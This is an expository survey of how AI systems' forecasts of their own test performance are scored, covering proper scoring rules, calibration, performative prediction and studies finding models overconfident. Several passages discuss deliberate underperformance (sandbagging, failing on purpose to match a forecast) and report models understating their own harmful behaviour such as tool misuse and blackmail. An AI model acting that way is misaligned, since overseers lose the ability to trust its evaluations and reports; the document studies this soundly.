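# Scoring AI systems that forecast their own performance on the tests being scored

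## What a self-forecast is and how forecasts are scored

A self-forecast is an AI system's prediction of its own result or behaviour on a test. Suppose a tester asks a language model how many of 100 mathematics problems it will solve, and the model answers 70. The model then takes the test. If it solves 52, its forecast was 18 too high.

Such forecasts would be useful if they were accurate. Tests are expensive and cover only a small part of the tasks a system is given in use. A system that could predict which tasks it would fail could pass them to a person. But an agent carrying out a cyberattack is also more dangerous if it can predict which steps will work, because every failed step risks detection.

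Statisticians have a well-developed theory of how to score forecasts, much of it from meteorology. The theory assumes that a forecast does not affect its outcome. That assumption can fail for self-forecasts, because the same model makes the forecast and takes the test.

### Kinds of self-forecast

The simplest self-forecast concerns a single test item. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked models for the probability that they would solve each of 1,140 Python programming tasks, and had them attempt each task in a separate prompt. The outcome is 1 for success and 0 for failure.

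The question about the 100 problems asks for a total score instead. In *Quantifying uncert-AI-nty*, Cash, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2025) also asked for a total. After a practice round of a drawing game, a chatbot estimated how many of the next 20 sketches it would identify. The probabilities in single-item forecasts add up to the expected number of successes, but a model may give a different number when asked for the total directly. Good forecasts for single questions also don't guarantee a good picture of whole tests. In *Self-Preservation in Language Models* (2026), Qwen3-4B gave better single-question forecasts than the smaller Qwen3-1.7B, but its confidence was a worse guide to which of seven capabilities it was strongest in.

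A system can also forecast how often it will behave in a certain way. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) measured how often a model drops a correct answer when the user pushes back. They measured this rate for each subject in a large set of exam questions and asked the model to predict it. They scored the predictions by their correlation with the measured rates across subjects, and by the average size and direction of the errors.

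A language model also has a success rate on a single problem, because its answer can vary from one run to the next. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) gives a model a question with the reference answer and has it estimate the probability that its own answer would match. It then samples the model's answers repeatedly and counts the matches. In one example, all five samples missed the reference answer, so the measured rate was zero. The "true probability" of success can therefore be defined as the share of successes over many attempts under the same conditions.

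Forecasts also differ in their timing. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, collected them from coding agents before the attempt, at 25%, 50% and 75% of the way through, and after it. In their worked example, the forecast of success was 72% before any code existed, 78% midway and 92% for the finished patch. Another agent, told to look for bugs, still gave 85%, but the patch failed. The forecaster in these experiments was a separate copy of the model that did the work, so "self" means the same underlying model, not the same run.

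A later forecast draws on more information, but studies disagree on whether it is more accurate. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) reports that forecasts improved after solving in most subjects, while Kaddour and colleagues found that later forecasts tended to be less accurate. An early forecast can influence the whole attempt, whereas one made afterward can't change the work but can still change how a reviewer treats it.

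Researchers have to make sure that a model makes its forecast before it attempts the task. Reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer, can solve a short task in that hidden working and then report a "forecast" of something they have already done. Barkan and colleagues therefore set the reasoning allowance to zero for their single-step tasks. In *Blind Spots* (2026), a study of tasks in a computer terminal, the model makes its estimate from the text of the task alone, without access to the terminal. The researchers average five of these estimates and score the average against separate attempts.

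### Scoring rules

A scoring rule assigns a number to a probability forecast once the outcome is known. The choice of rule matters because a forecaster may learn to pursue a good score instead of an accurate forecast. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, described weather forecasters who were "playing the system" by working out which forecast would score best, which was often easier than predicting the weather. He proposed a rule that would give them no reason to do so.

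For a single yes-or-no event, let p be the forecast probability of success and let y be 1 if the system succeeds and 0 if it fails. The two most common rules are:

- Brier loss: (p − y)²
- Log score: −log p after a success, −log(1 − p) after a failure

Both are penalties, so lower is better. As Waghmare and Ziegel (2025) point out in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, part of the literature reverses the sign and treats scores as rewards, but the mathematics is the same.

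Now suppose the true probability of success is q. The forecaster pays (1 − p)² with probability q and p² with probability 1 − q, so the expected Brier loss is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The forecaster cannot change q(1 − q), which reflects how uncertain the event is. The other term, (p − q)², is zero only when the forecast equals the true probability. If the true success rate is 0.7, the expected penalty is 0.21 for a forecast of 0.7 and 0.22 for a forecast of 0.8. The table gives further values. It uses natural logarithms for the log score and includes the absolute difference between forecast and outcome for comparison.

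| Forecast (true rate 0.7) | Expected Brier loss | Expected log score | Expected absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 0.7 | 0.21 | 0.61 | 0.42 |
| 0.8 | 0.22 | 0.64 | 0.38 |
| 0.9 | 0.25 | 0.76 | 0.34 |
| 1.0 | 0.30 | infinite | 0.30 |

A scoring rule is strictly proper if its expected score is best only when the forecast equals the true probability. Brier loss and the log score are both strictly proper. Under such a rule, a forecaster expects its best score when it reports what it actually believes, which is why Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, describe these rules as encouraging honesty. Absolute error is not strictly proper, because a forecaster who believes the probability is 0.7 minimizes its expected error by forecasting 1.

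Some rules are proper without being strictly proper. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) gives the example of zero–one loss, which counts only whether the forecast fell on the correct side of one half. Under this rule, a forecaster who believes the probability is 0.7 can do no better than to report 0.7, but would expect the same score from reporting 0.51 or 0.99.

Every strictly proper rule gives the true probability the best expected score, but two such rules can rank other forecasts differently. If the true rate is 0.7, a forecaster who always forecasts 1.0 has a lower expected Brier loss (0.30) than one who always forecasts 0.3 (0.37). The log score reverses this ranking, because a single failure after a forecast of 1.0 gives an infinite loss. Waghmare and Ziegel note that such differences can persist even with unlimited data, so a tester has to choose the rule with its purpose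 in mind.

To forecast its total score, a model can assign a probability to each possible result from 0 to 100. The usual scoring rule is the continuous ranked probability score, which applies Brier loss to each claim of the form "the score will be at most x" and adds up the results. This rule is also strictly proper. In most experiments on language models, the model instead predicts a single number, and researchers report how far it was from the actual total.

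### Calibration and discrimination

Brier illustrated his rule with real forecasts for ten occasions, three of which had rain. Someone who forecast a 0.3 chance of rain every time would have had an average loss of 0.21, compared with 0.095 for the real forecasts. (Brier gives 0.42 instead of 0.21 because he added the losses for "rain" and "no rain".) The constant forecast matches the overall frequency of rain exactly, but it doesn't help distinguish wet days from dry ones.

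Calibration is the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) calls a forecaster of yes-or-no outcomes calibrated if, among all the occasions on which it forecasts a probability v, the event happens a fraction v of the time. The most common measure of calibration is expected calibration error (ECE). To compute it, a tester sorts the forecasts into bins, often ten of equal width, and takes the gap between the average forecast and the actual success rate in each bin. ECE is the average of those gaps, weighted by the number of forecasts in each bin, and its best possible value is zero.

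Discrimination is the ability to give higher probabilities to tasks the system succeeds at than to tasks it fails. It is usually measured by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which equals the probability that a randomly chosen success received a higher forecast than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and a value of 1 means the ordering is perfect. Terminology varies across the literature. Psychologists speak of absolute and relative accuracy, and *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition* (2026) uses "calibration" for the ordering of items, which most other work calls discrimination.

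A forecaster can have good calibration without good discrimination, or the reverse. If the model solves 70 problems on the 100-problem test after forecasting 0.7 for every problem, its ECE is 0 and its AUROC is 0.5, which means perfect calibration and no discrimination. If it had instead forecast 0.99 for each problem it solved and 0.92 for each one it failed, its AUROC would be 1, which means perfect discrimination. But all its forecasts would fall in the top bin, with an average of 0.97 against a success rate of 0.70, so its ECE would be 0.27.

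Brier loss, which is sensitive to both properties, is better for the constant forecaster here, at 0.21 against 0.25. A tester might well prefer the other forecaster, because anyone who noticed the pattern could read "0.92" as "will fail" and know exactly which problems to check. No adjustment can extract that information from a constant 0.7. The constant forecaster also shows why ECE is a poor target on its own, because a system can reduce it to zero by stating its average success rate every time.

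Real models can also do well on one of the two properties and poorly on the other. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained a model to answer multi-step questions and measured its confidence in different ways. The probability that the model assigned to the words of its answer had an AUROC of 0.72 and an ECE of 0.36. A simple classifier that took the model's internal state as input had a much better ECE, 0.10, but an AUROC of only 0.55. Calibration is also the easier of the two to correct afterwards. When Kaddour and colleagues fitted a curve that converts one model's stated probabilities into observed frequencies, the model's ECE fell from 0.42 to 0.01. Such a curve keeps the forecasts in the same order, so it could not change the model's AUROC, which was 0.58.

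### The no-influence assumption

Propriety assumes that the forecast does not affect the outcome, so the true success rate stays at 0.7 in every row of the table above while the forecast changes. *Theory and Applications of Proper Scoring Rules* (2014) presents scoring as a game in which a person states a forecast and Nature then reveals the outcome. The forecast affects the penalty but not the outcome. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) states this assumption explicitly, then drops it, with AI forecasters in mind.

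Forecasting a 70% chance of rain tomorrow does not affect whether it rains. The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that economic forecasts are different, because an authoritative forecast changes what people do and so changes the economy it describes. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, trace the modern study of this problem to him and give the example of a traffic service that reports a clear road and so sends drivers onto it. Whether a forecast can affect its outcome depends on whether anything that influences the outcome responds to the forecast, rather than on Morgenstern's distinction between natural and social events. Long-range climate forecasts affect the climate by influencing policy, while an economic forecast that nobody sees has no effect on the economy.

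A self-forecast can often affect the result it predicts. If the forecast stays in the text the model reads while it works, "I will probably fail this" could lead to a different attempt than "this is easy". A tester who sees the forecast may allow more time or choose another problem. A system that can control how well it performs could also make its result match its forecast. Researchers can prevent the first of these effects by asking for the forecast in one conversation and running the attempt in another, as Barkan and colleagues did.

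The response function f describes how a forecast affects the system's chance of success. If the system forecasts p, its true probability of success is then f(p). A fixed point is a forecast that is true once made, so f(p) = p.

*Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (2022) uses one of the simplest response functions, a weighted average of the forecast and the probability the event would have had without it. If the forecast has zero weight, f is constant and the ordinary theory applies. With equal weights and an original probability of 0.7, a forecast of 0.7 is a fixed point, while a forecast of 0.8 moves the true probability to 0.75. The expected Brier loss is 0.19 for forecasting 0.8 and 0.21 for forecasting 0.7, so the rule favours the inaccurate forecast over the accurate one, even though it is still strictly proper by definition.

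In this setting, an honest forecast equals what the system believes will happen given that it makes that very forecast. This definition assumes that the system can be said to have beliefs, as Oesterheld and colleagues acknowledge. Whether an honest forecast exists depends on f, and there may be several, in which case someone has to decide which one the system should give. Incentives raise further questions about what a scoring rule rewards once the forecast affects the result, what changes if the system can fail on purpose, and what training on such scores would teach it. The practical problem for a tester is how to keep the forecast from affecting the result. How much these issues matter depends partly on how well current models can forecast their own performance.

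## How well current models forecast themselves

Language models usually overestimate how well they will do on a test. Most are slightly better than chance at predicting which tasks they will solve. Much of this ability seems to come from recognising hard tasks, which another model can often do just as well.

Kaddour and colleagues trace the question of whether models can forecast their own performance to Kadavath and colleagues, who showed in 2022 that language models can predict which factual questions they will answer correctly. Newer studies use longer tasks, such as repairing a large program, and some compare a model's forecasts with those of outsiders.

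### Forecasts before the attempt

In their first experiment, on the 1,140 Python tasks, Barkan and colleagues told each model not to solve the problem yet, but warned that it might have to later and that failing after predicting success would be "a very costly mistake". They tested Llama, GPT and Claude models, up to GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Every model's average forecast still exceeded its success rate. Most models discriminated better than chance, but newer and larger ones were generally no better at it. Among Claude models, however, overconfidence fell steadily and discrimination tended to improve as general ability rose, though most of them still discriminated less well than several Llama and GPT models.

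A single attempt per task is a noisy measure of what a model can do. *Blind Spots* compared each model's forecasts with its success rate over 32 attempts at each task. On the easier of its two sets of terminal tasks, GLM-5.2, a large open-weight model, forecast a success rate 13 percentage points too high. The forecasts of two small models, Tmax-9B and Qwen3.5-9B, were 22 and 38 points too high. On the harder set, the three models' forecasts were 15, 24 and 41 points too high, respectively. All three models lowered their forecasts for the harder tasks, but by less than their success rates fell.

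GLM-5.2 had the lowest Brier loss on the easier set, 0.21. It solved about 73% of those tasks per attempt, so forecasting 73% every time would have given a slightly lower loss of 0.20, although nobody could have known the right constant beforehand. On one task, GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.5-9B both forecast an 88% chance of success, but GLM-5.2 succeeded in 26 of its 32 attempts and Qwen3.5-9B in none.

### Forecasts during and after the attempt

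Barkan and colleagues also tested whether forecasts improve as a model works. They used 499 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, each of which requires fixing a reported problem in an existing program. Each of ten models could make up to 70 tool calls, such as running a command or a test, and had to state its chance of success after each call. These forecasts stayed in the model's conversation as it worked.

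All ten models were overconfident. The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o became substantially less overconfident. The Sonnet models quickly gained confidence on tasks they went on to solve, which improved their discrimination at first. Their confidence on tasks they went on to fail rose more slowly but kept rising, and by the later steps their discrimination had fallen below its starting value. Only four of the ten models discriminated significantly better after submitting their work than after the first step. Reasoning models did no better than the rest.

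Kaddour and colleagues used 100 random tasks from SWE-bench Pro, where the average fix changes 107 lines across four files. The forecaster was a separate copy of the model attempting the tasks. Before each attempt, it could read the program but not run it. During the attempt it saw the work so far, and afterwards it saw the finished patch. The table shows the average forecasts.

| When the forecaster was asked | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
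|---|---|---|---|
| Before the attempt | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| 25% of the way through | 67% | 87% | 58% |
| 50% of the way through | 63% | 80% | 37% |
| 75% of the way through | 47% | 67% | 17% |
| After the attempt | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| After the attempt, looking for bugs | 61% | 62% | 47% |
| **Actual success rate** | **35%** | **22%** | **27%** |

The models' forecasts of success fell as they worked, and Claude's ended up below its true success rate. Average confidence fell almost equally on attempts that would succeed and attempts that would fail, and the two averages stayed within five points of each other. The lower forecasts were closer to the overall success rate, but they didn't show that a model had noticed trouble in a particular attempt, so they couldn't be used to decide which attempts to stop.

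The forecaster regained confidence when it saw a finished patch. One task was to add a dark-mode setting to a web browser. Before the attempt, the forecaster gave a 45% chance of success because the fix depended on an exact name that it could not look up. After reading a plausible patch, it gave 82%, but the patch failed.

Looking for bugs reduced overconfidence in all three models, but perhaps for different reasons. It lowered GPT's forecasts by 11 points on successful patches and 12 points on failed ones, which is much the same as subtracting a constant. It lowered Claude's by 8 points on successes and 16 on failures, so looking for bugs may have revealed real information about the patches. In one case, an ordinary reviewer gave a patch that failed an 85% chance of success, while a reviewer looking for bugs noticed that the new data would never reach the program's output and gave it 25%.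 The difference between Claude's two reductions could still have arisen by chance in a sample of this size (p = 0.09).

The sample also limits what the study can show about discrimination. GPT's AUROC was 0.62 before the attempt (95% interval 0.50 to 0.75) and 0.58 after (0.46 to 0.70). Claude's was 0.64 before (0.49 to 0.78) and 0.55 after (0.42 to 0.67). All four intervals include 0.5, so the data don't show whether these forecasts beat chance, or whether the forecasts made before the attempt were better. The overconfidence is much too large to be in similar doubt. Forecasting 35% for every GPT task would have given a Brier loss of 0.23, compared with 0.40 for the model's forecasts after the attempt.

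Favouritism does not explain the overconfidence. On 25 tasks, GPT gave its own patches an average estimated chance of success of 74% and Gemini's 51%, but Gemini also rated GPT's patches higher, at 91% compared with 72% for its own. GPT had the higher success rate on the full set of tasks, so both models may have given higher estimates to the better patches.

Models from later in 2026 make similar errors. In *AgentTime* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 estimated their scores on ProgramBench, a programming benchmark with hidden tests. Both overestimated by about 20 points on average, and their estimates had little relation to their scores on individual tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol estimated scores in the mid-90s for some runs that scored below 50%. In one case, two models recognised that their work had gone badly but still estimated about 70%; the true scores were 7% and 14.5%.

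*OWE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of long engineering tasks, gave each model the log of its own finished run and asked it to forecast its score on hidden tests. Every model's average forecast was too high, by between 13 points (Beam 1.0) and 40 points (Gemini 4 Argon). The models also forecast their scores on separate development cases. They anticipated only 27% of the gap between the two scores where the hidden cases differed by design, and 55% where the provided cases came with their answers. Part of the overconfidence therefore comes from expecting work that passes the visible checks to also pass the hidden ones.

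### Decisions based on forecasts

Barkan and colleagues tested whether models act on the probabilities they state by offering them a series of nine contracts. Each contract described a Python task, paid $1 for a correct solution and charged $1 for a wrong one. The model stated its chance of success, accepted or declined, and learned the result of every contract it accepted. On average, half the tasks came from 271 that all the original models had solved and half from 193 that all of them had failed, so accepting every contract would earn nothing on average, the same as declining them all. A model that knew exactly which tasks it could solve would earn an average of 50 cents per contract offered.

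The researchers could predict nearly every contract decision by assuming that the model accepted whenever its stated probability passed a certain threshold. The models chose sensibly given their forecasts, but the forecasts were too high, so the models earned less than they could have.

Experience helped some models. By the fifth contract, Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting only about half of those offered, and its profit rose. Its forecasts had fallen only slightly and its discrimination had not improved, so it gained mainly by becoming more cautious. GPT-4.1 barely changed its forecasts or its acceptance rate over nine contracts, and its profit stayed near zero. Every model's average forecast was still above 50% on the ninth contract, even though each model could complete only half of the tasks.

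The same overconfidence would hinder a model that tried to score below its ability on purpose. To hit a target score, it would have to choose questions to fail and know which of the rest it could solve. Barkan and colleagues expect an overconfident model to score well below its target, which might reveal that it was underperforming on purpose.

### Outside forecasters as a control

A model can forecast its own results better than chance without knowing anything about itself, because some tasks are hard for every model and anyone who recognises them can predict failures. To test for self-knowledge, evaluators can give the same information to an outside forecaster, either another model or a person. If the outsider does equally well, the self-forecast is not evidence of self-knowledge. If the outsider does worse despite being just as good at judging tasks, the model being tested may have information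 that others lack.

Results are hard to interpret without this control. Ezra, Weizman and Azaria provide an example in *The Self-Execution Benchmark* (2025). Earlier tests of self-knowledge, such as the Situational Awareness Dataset of 2024, mostly asked models for facts about themselves and their circumstances. Ezra and colleagues instead had 15 models predict their own responses, and collected the actual responses in separate sessions. There were three tests:

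- **Associations.** The model predicted which words it would list as associations for a target word. The best model, o4-mini, was right about 63% of the words.
- **Refusals.** The model predicted whether it would answer each of about 1,000 questions, some of them about crime or other dangerous subjects. Gemini 2.5 Pro was right only 32% of the time. Nearly all models erred mostly by predicting a refusal and then answering.
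- **Difficulty.** The model ranked four exam questions by how hard they would be for it, judged by whether it answered correctly and how much text it needed. The larger models put about 70% of the pairs in the right order, and the smaller ones about 60%.

The study compares these figures with 50%, which it treats as the score for guessing. Most of the words in the association test did not appear in the models' lists, so a forecaster who always said "no" would also have beaten 50%. In the difficulty test, a model could do well by knowing which exam questions are hard in general. The models could therefore have earned their better scores without self-knowledge, though their poor scores do show that they often failed to anticipate their own behaviour.

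A model can forecast a good deal about other models' scores from descriptions of the experiments alone. In *Anticipatory Evaluation of Language Models*, Park, Mendes and colleagues (2026) took benchmark results from published papers, removed the names and numbers from the description of each experiment, and had GPT-5 forecast the reported scores. On 1,523 results from 2025 papers, its average error was 14.6 points, compared with 23.0 for always guessing the overall average. On a smaller set, its average error was 13.6 points, compared with 19.6 for human experts.

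By comparison, Gemini 4 Argon's forecasts of its own scores in *OWE-Bench* must have been off by at least 40 points on average, because the average error cannot be smaller than the average bias. The tasks differ too much to compare the two directly, but a model that has seen its own work can still make larger errors than an outsider who has seen only a description of someone else's.

Blandfort and Pawar made the most systematic use of outside forecasters. Their nine evaluations cover exam accuracy and eight kinds of behaviour, including demographic bias, lying under pressure, misuse of tools and blackmail. They tested six small or medium-sized models and three frontier models (Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro). They tested each frontier model once with reasoning on and once with it off, which makes twelve entries. Every evaluation has several conditions, such as exam subjects,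 each with its own rate to predict.

The researchers varied what the forecaster knew and whom the question was about. In one version, they asked how often "you" would do something, and in another, they asked the same about capable AI agents in general. They also used other models as forecasters. The table shows the average correlation between predicted and measured rates, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

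| Information given | Asked about itself | Asked about AI agents in general | Other models as forecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| A description of the situation | +0.04 | +0.16 | +0.10 |
| The model's measured rates in other conditions | +0.19 | not reported | +0.28 |
| The exact test items | +0.24 | +0.28 | +0.35 |

The middle figure in the last column comes from Claude Sonnet 4, which read the same record of measured rates. The other two figures in that column use the average of other models' predictions about themselves as the prediction for the target model. More information improved the forecasts, but in every row, forecasts from other models did at least as well as the target model's forecast of itself.

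An average of several forecasts is usually better than a single one, so the comparison with +0.35 is not entirely fair. Blandfort and Pawar therefore also checked whether each model's predictions fitted its own behaviour better than that of other models. With the exact items, predictions correlated at +0.27 with the model's own behaviour and at +0.25 with that of other models. If the models had been drawing on knowledge of themselves, the correlation with their own behaviour should have been clearly higher.

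Noise could also have hidden real self-knowledge. In some evaluations the researchers measured a rate from only 20 questions per subject, so a true rate of 50% would typically come out about 11 points too high or too low. They therefore estimated a noise ceiling for each case, the correlation a perfect predictor would reach given this error, and dropped cases where it was too low. With the exact items, the typical self-forecast reached only 27% of the ceiling. The average measured behaviour of the other models, used as a predictor, reached 69%, so the self-forecasts missed a good deal that could be predicted.

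The evaluations also differed in how much of the variation in results was specific to each model. In the exam-accuracy evaluation, the closest of the nine to an ordinary capability test, models largely struggled with the same subjects. Only about 4% of the reliable variation was specific to the model, so even perfect self-knowledge would have been hard to detect. In the evaluation where the model played an airline agent whose customers demanded things that company policy forbade, the share was about 97%. Models' forecasts of their own policy violations still scored only +0.11. This result is not conclusive, because there were only seven conditions per model and the forecaster saw only the start of a long conversation.

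The study's results are consistent with a little self-knowledge. After the researchers allowed for the measured behaviour of other models, predictions based on the exact items still correlated with the model's own behaviour at +0.12 (95% interval 0.05 to 0.20). Some or all of this correlation could come from reading the items carefully, which an outsider could also do.

Models consistently gave more flattering forecasts when asked about themselves than when asked about AI agents in general. Their predicted rates of harmful behaviour were 15 points lower when they were given a description of the test and 9 points lower when they were given the exact items, while their predicted exam accuracy was higher. In an evaluation of tool misuse under pressure, models predicted almost no misbehaviour by themselves and understated their actual rate by 42 points. Testers therefore get a less biased forecast,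 and one at least as accurate, by asking about AI agents in general.

The frontier models' reports about themselves were not detectably more accurate than the smaller models'. The estimated difference was +0.02, with an interval from −0.12 to +0.17, so the frontier models could still be modestly more accurate.

A comparison with newer models gave a similar result. In *rTaste* (2026), AI research agents designed small experiments based on a published paper and forecast whether certain events would occur in them. An outside reader, a model that saw only the paper and the agents' written plans, forecast the same events. The agents had an average Brier loss of 0.192, better than the 0.240 from always forecasting the average rate of such events. But their advantage over the outside reader was only 0.006, well within the margin of error, and averaging the forecasts of six outside readers lowered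 the loss to 0.179. GPT-6 Astra and three other models overestimated the chances of their events, while Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5 underestimated them. These events concern the result of an experiment more than the agent's own skill, so the agent had less of an advantage than it would when forecasting its own performance on a test.

An outsider should find it harder to predict which attempts at a task will fail than which tasks a model will fail, because the task is the same in every attempt. There is little evidence that models can predict which of their own attempts will fail. Even after training on the outcomes of their own work, the agents in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) mainly learned which tasks they would fail, not which attempts.

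### Evidence that models have some access to themselves

A model could contain information about its chances of success but fail to use it when asked for a forecast. Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, looked for such information in six open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They recorded each model's internal activity, a long list of numbers, after it had read a question but before it began to answer. They averaged these lists separately for the questions the model went on to answer correctly and those it got wrong, then took the difference between the two averages. This difference defines a direction, and they scored new questions by how far the model's activity lay along it. They call this simple detector a linear probe.

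The probe learned from general trivia questions and then had to predict the model's success on new subjects. Its AUROC was 5 to 18 points higher than the best alternative's on questions about cities, and 10 to 22 points higher on the birth years of notable people. The alternatives included the confidence the model stated in words and outside forecasters, which learned from the text of the questions and the model's past results. One outside forecaster did slightly better than the probe on trivia, but the outside forecasters did much worse when the subject changed. This suggests that they had learned which trivia questions tend to be hard, while the probe had learned something about the model's own knowledge.

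Neither the probe nor any of the alternatives predicted success well on GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems. The researchers also extracted the information themselves, whereas a tester who asks the model for a forecast gets its stated confidence, which did worse than the probe.

Some experiments test whether models can act on such a signal without describing it. *Do frontier LLMs know what they know*, an interim report on the forum LessWrong, had models either answer a question or pass it to a teammate to maximise the team's score. Most models tended to keep the questions they had answered correctly in an earlier test, but the correlation was modest, at most 0.32. Even that may overstate their self-knowledge, because models could use surface features such as the length of a question to guess whether it was hard.

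A second game in the report tested whether models can tell what they would have said. The researchers showed a model a question from the earlier test without its answer, told it that the answer had been wrong, and asked for a different one. The model could only do this reliably if it could work out its earlier answer. Several models changed their answers more often than when they were told only that their response had been lost. However, the answers of Gemini 2.0 Flash and Grok 3 also became more random, so these models may have changed their answers by responding more randomly instead of working out what they had said before. The report concludes that most of the models may have used a substitute strategy like this.

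Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested whether a model can report on its internal state. He recorded the pattern of activity that a concept, such as text in capital letters, produces in a Claude model. He then added this pattern to the model's activity and asked whether it noticed an injected thought. At the best location and strength, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20% of the time, before they had written anything they could have inferred it from. Lindsey calls the ability "highly unreliable" and notes that the set-up is unlike anything in a model's normal use.

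Lindsey's criteria for introspection are also useful for judging self-forecasts. A model's report must be accurate, and it must depend on the state it describes, so that a different state would have led to a different report. This dependence must run through the model's internal processing, not through its reading of its own output. The model must also represent the fact that it is in that state, which Lindsey does not claim to have shown directly. A forecast of 70% can be accurate and still fail the other criteria. A model might forecast 70% because most models solve about 70% of such problems, and it would then give the same number if its own abilities changed.

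*Me, Myself, and π* (Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest evidence that a model can predict its own responses better than other models can. In one task, a model predicts a particular word, such as the fifth, of the response it would give to a prompt. In another, it predicts which side it would choose in an ethical dilemma if it could reason first. The model has to make these predictions without any written reasoning. On average, models predicted their own responses better than other models did (p = 0.021).

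This seems to conflict with the results of Blandfort and Pawar, but one study had models predict their response to a single prompt, and the other had them predict a rate across many situations. A model predicting its response to one prompt is given that prompt, and may do much of the processing that would produce the response. No single run contains a rate across many situations. Blandfort and Pawar suggest a similar explanation. A test score is also a rate across many situations, so a model that predicts single responses well may not predict its score well.

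A model may also do well on these tasks without any information about its own behaviour. When asked which side it would choose in a dilemma, it could choose a side on the spot and give that as its prediction. Naphade and colleagues tested this by comparing GPT-5.2's predictions with the choices it made when it had to answer at once and those it made after reasoning. The predictions were closer to the choices made after reasoning, so the model was doing more than giving its immediate answer. But the researchers suspect, from their analysis of a different model, that asking for a prediction leads a model to consider the dilemma more broadly. In that case, the prediction would be a better-considered answer to the dilemma and would not require information about the model's own behaviour.

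### What separate runs leave out

In most of these studies, the model takes the test without seeing the forecast. Barkan and colleagues' first experiment, *Blind Spots*, and the studies by Kaddour and colleagues and by Blandfort and Pawar all collect forecasts in one run and results in another. In *OWE-Bench*, the forecast comes after the work, so it cannot change the score. Automatic tests or fixed grading rules decide most of the results, leaving no human examiner for the forecast to influence.

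These precautions make forecast accuracy easy to measure because they keep the response function f flat, meaning that the forecast doesn't affect performance. But we can't tell from these studies what shape f would have if the model could see its forecast during the test. A model that forecasts 73% and succeeds 35% of the time in separate runs might do better, worse or the same after reading its forecast.

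In two of Barkan and colleagues' experiments, the model can read its own forecasts. In the contract experiment, it makes the forecast just before the decision and the attempt, and in the SWE-bench experiment, it may read dozens of its earlier forecasts as it works. The researchers ask the model in the SWE-bench experiment to try its best, but they also tell it that they are judging the accuracy of its forecasts and not its success at the task. A model that took this literally could make its forecasts more accurate by failing on purpose whenever it had predicted failure. The high forecasts give no sign that models did this, but the experiment was not designed to detect it.

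Neither experiment included matching runs without forecasts, so neither can show whether forecasting changed the results. Comparing results on tasks with high and low forecasts would not help, because a model tends to give higher forecasts on easier tasks. To measure f, researchers would have to vary the forecast while keeping the task the same, for example by placing "30%" in the model's context in some runs and "90%" in others.

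## Ways a forecast can change the result it predicts

No published study seems to have put different forecasts in a model's context as if they were its own and compared its test scores, so the shape of the response function f is unknown for current models. Related experiments show how a forecast could affect a result. The model may read the forecast and work differently, testers or software may act on it, or it may enter the training data of later models.

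A forecast can push the result towards itself. For example, a model that predicts a low score may give up early, so f rises with p. A forecast can also push the result away, as when a tester gives extra help to a model that predicts a low score, and then f falls as p rises.

### The model reads its own forecast

If a model makes its forecast in the same conversation as the attempt, it can read the forecast while it works. Asking for a confidence estimate seems to make little difference on average. *Darmok* (2026), a study of cryptic crosswords, gave models 463 clues with and without a request for confidence. On the clues that a model completed both ways, removing the request changed accuracy by about 0.3 percentage points for both Gemini and Claude. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026) also reports no change in accuracy across eight tasks. Forecasts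 could still have an effect, because the average would stay the same if high forecasts helped and low forecasts hurt by the same amount.

Telling a model how capable it is can change the quality of its work. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, gave seven models four kinds of writing task and ended each prompt by calling the model either "world-class" or "skilled" at the task. A panel of other models then compared the results without knowing which prompt had produced which. Leaving out ties, the "world-class" versions won 61.2% of the comparisons. The share was 74.4% for essays but only 54.4% for translations, which could be chance. Versions written with an added direct appeal for effort won 76.8%, so the models could do better work than they did by default. An optimistic forecast might therefore improve a model's work. The experiment provides less evidence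 about pessimistic forecasts, because both descriptions were flattering.

A pessimistic forecast could also make a model less likely to try. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*, trained open models on a few hundred short reactions to everyday events, such as a late bus. One version of each model learned reactions that reflected a belief that it was incapable, and another learned reactions to the same events that reflected the opposite belief. The "incapable" versions answered "I don't know" to factual questions 7 to 16 percentage points more often and were 9 to 14 points more likely to stop after being told that an answer was wrong. When "I don't know" was not an option, the two versions answered about equally many questions correctly, so their knowledge had not changed. Stating the belief in the prompt instead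 of training the model on reactions had similar effects in three of the four models tested.

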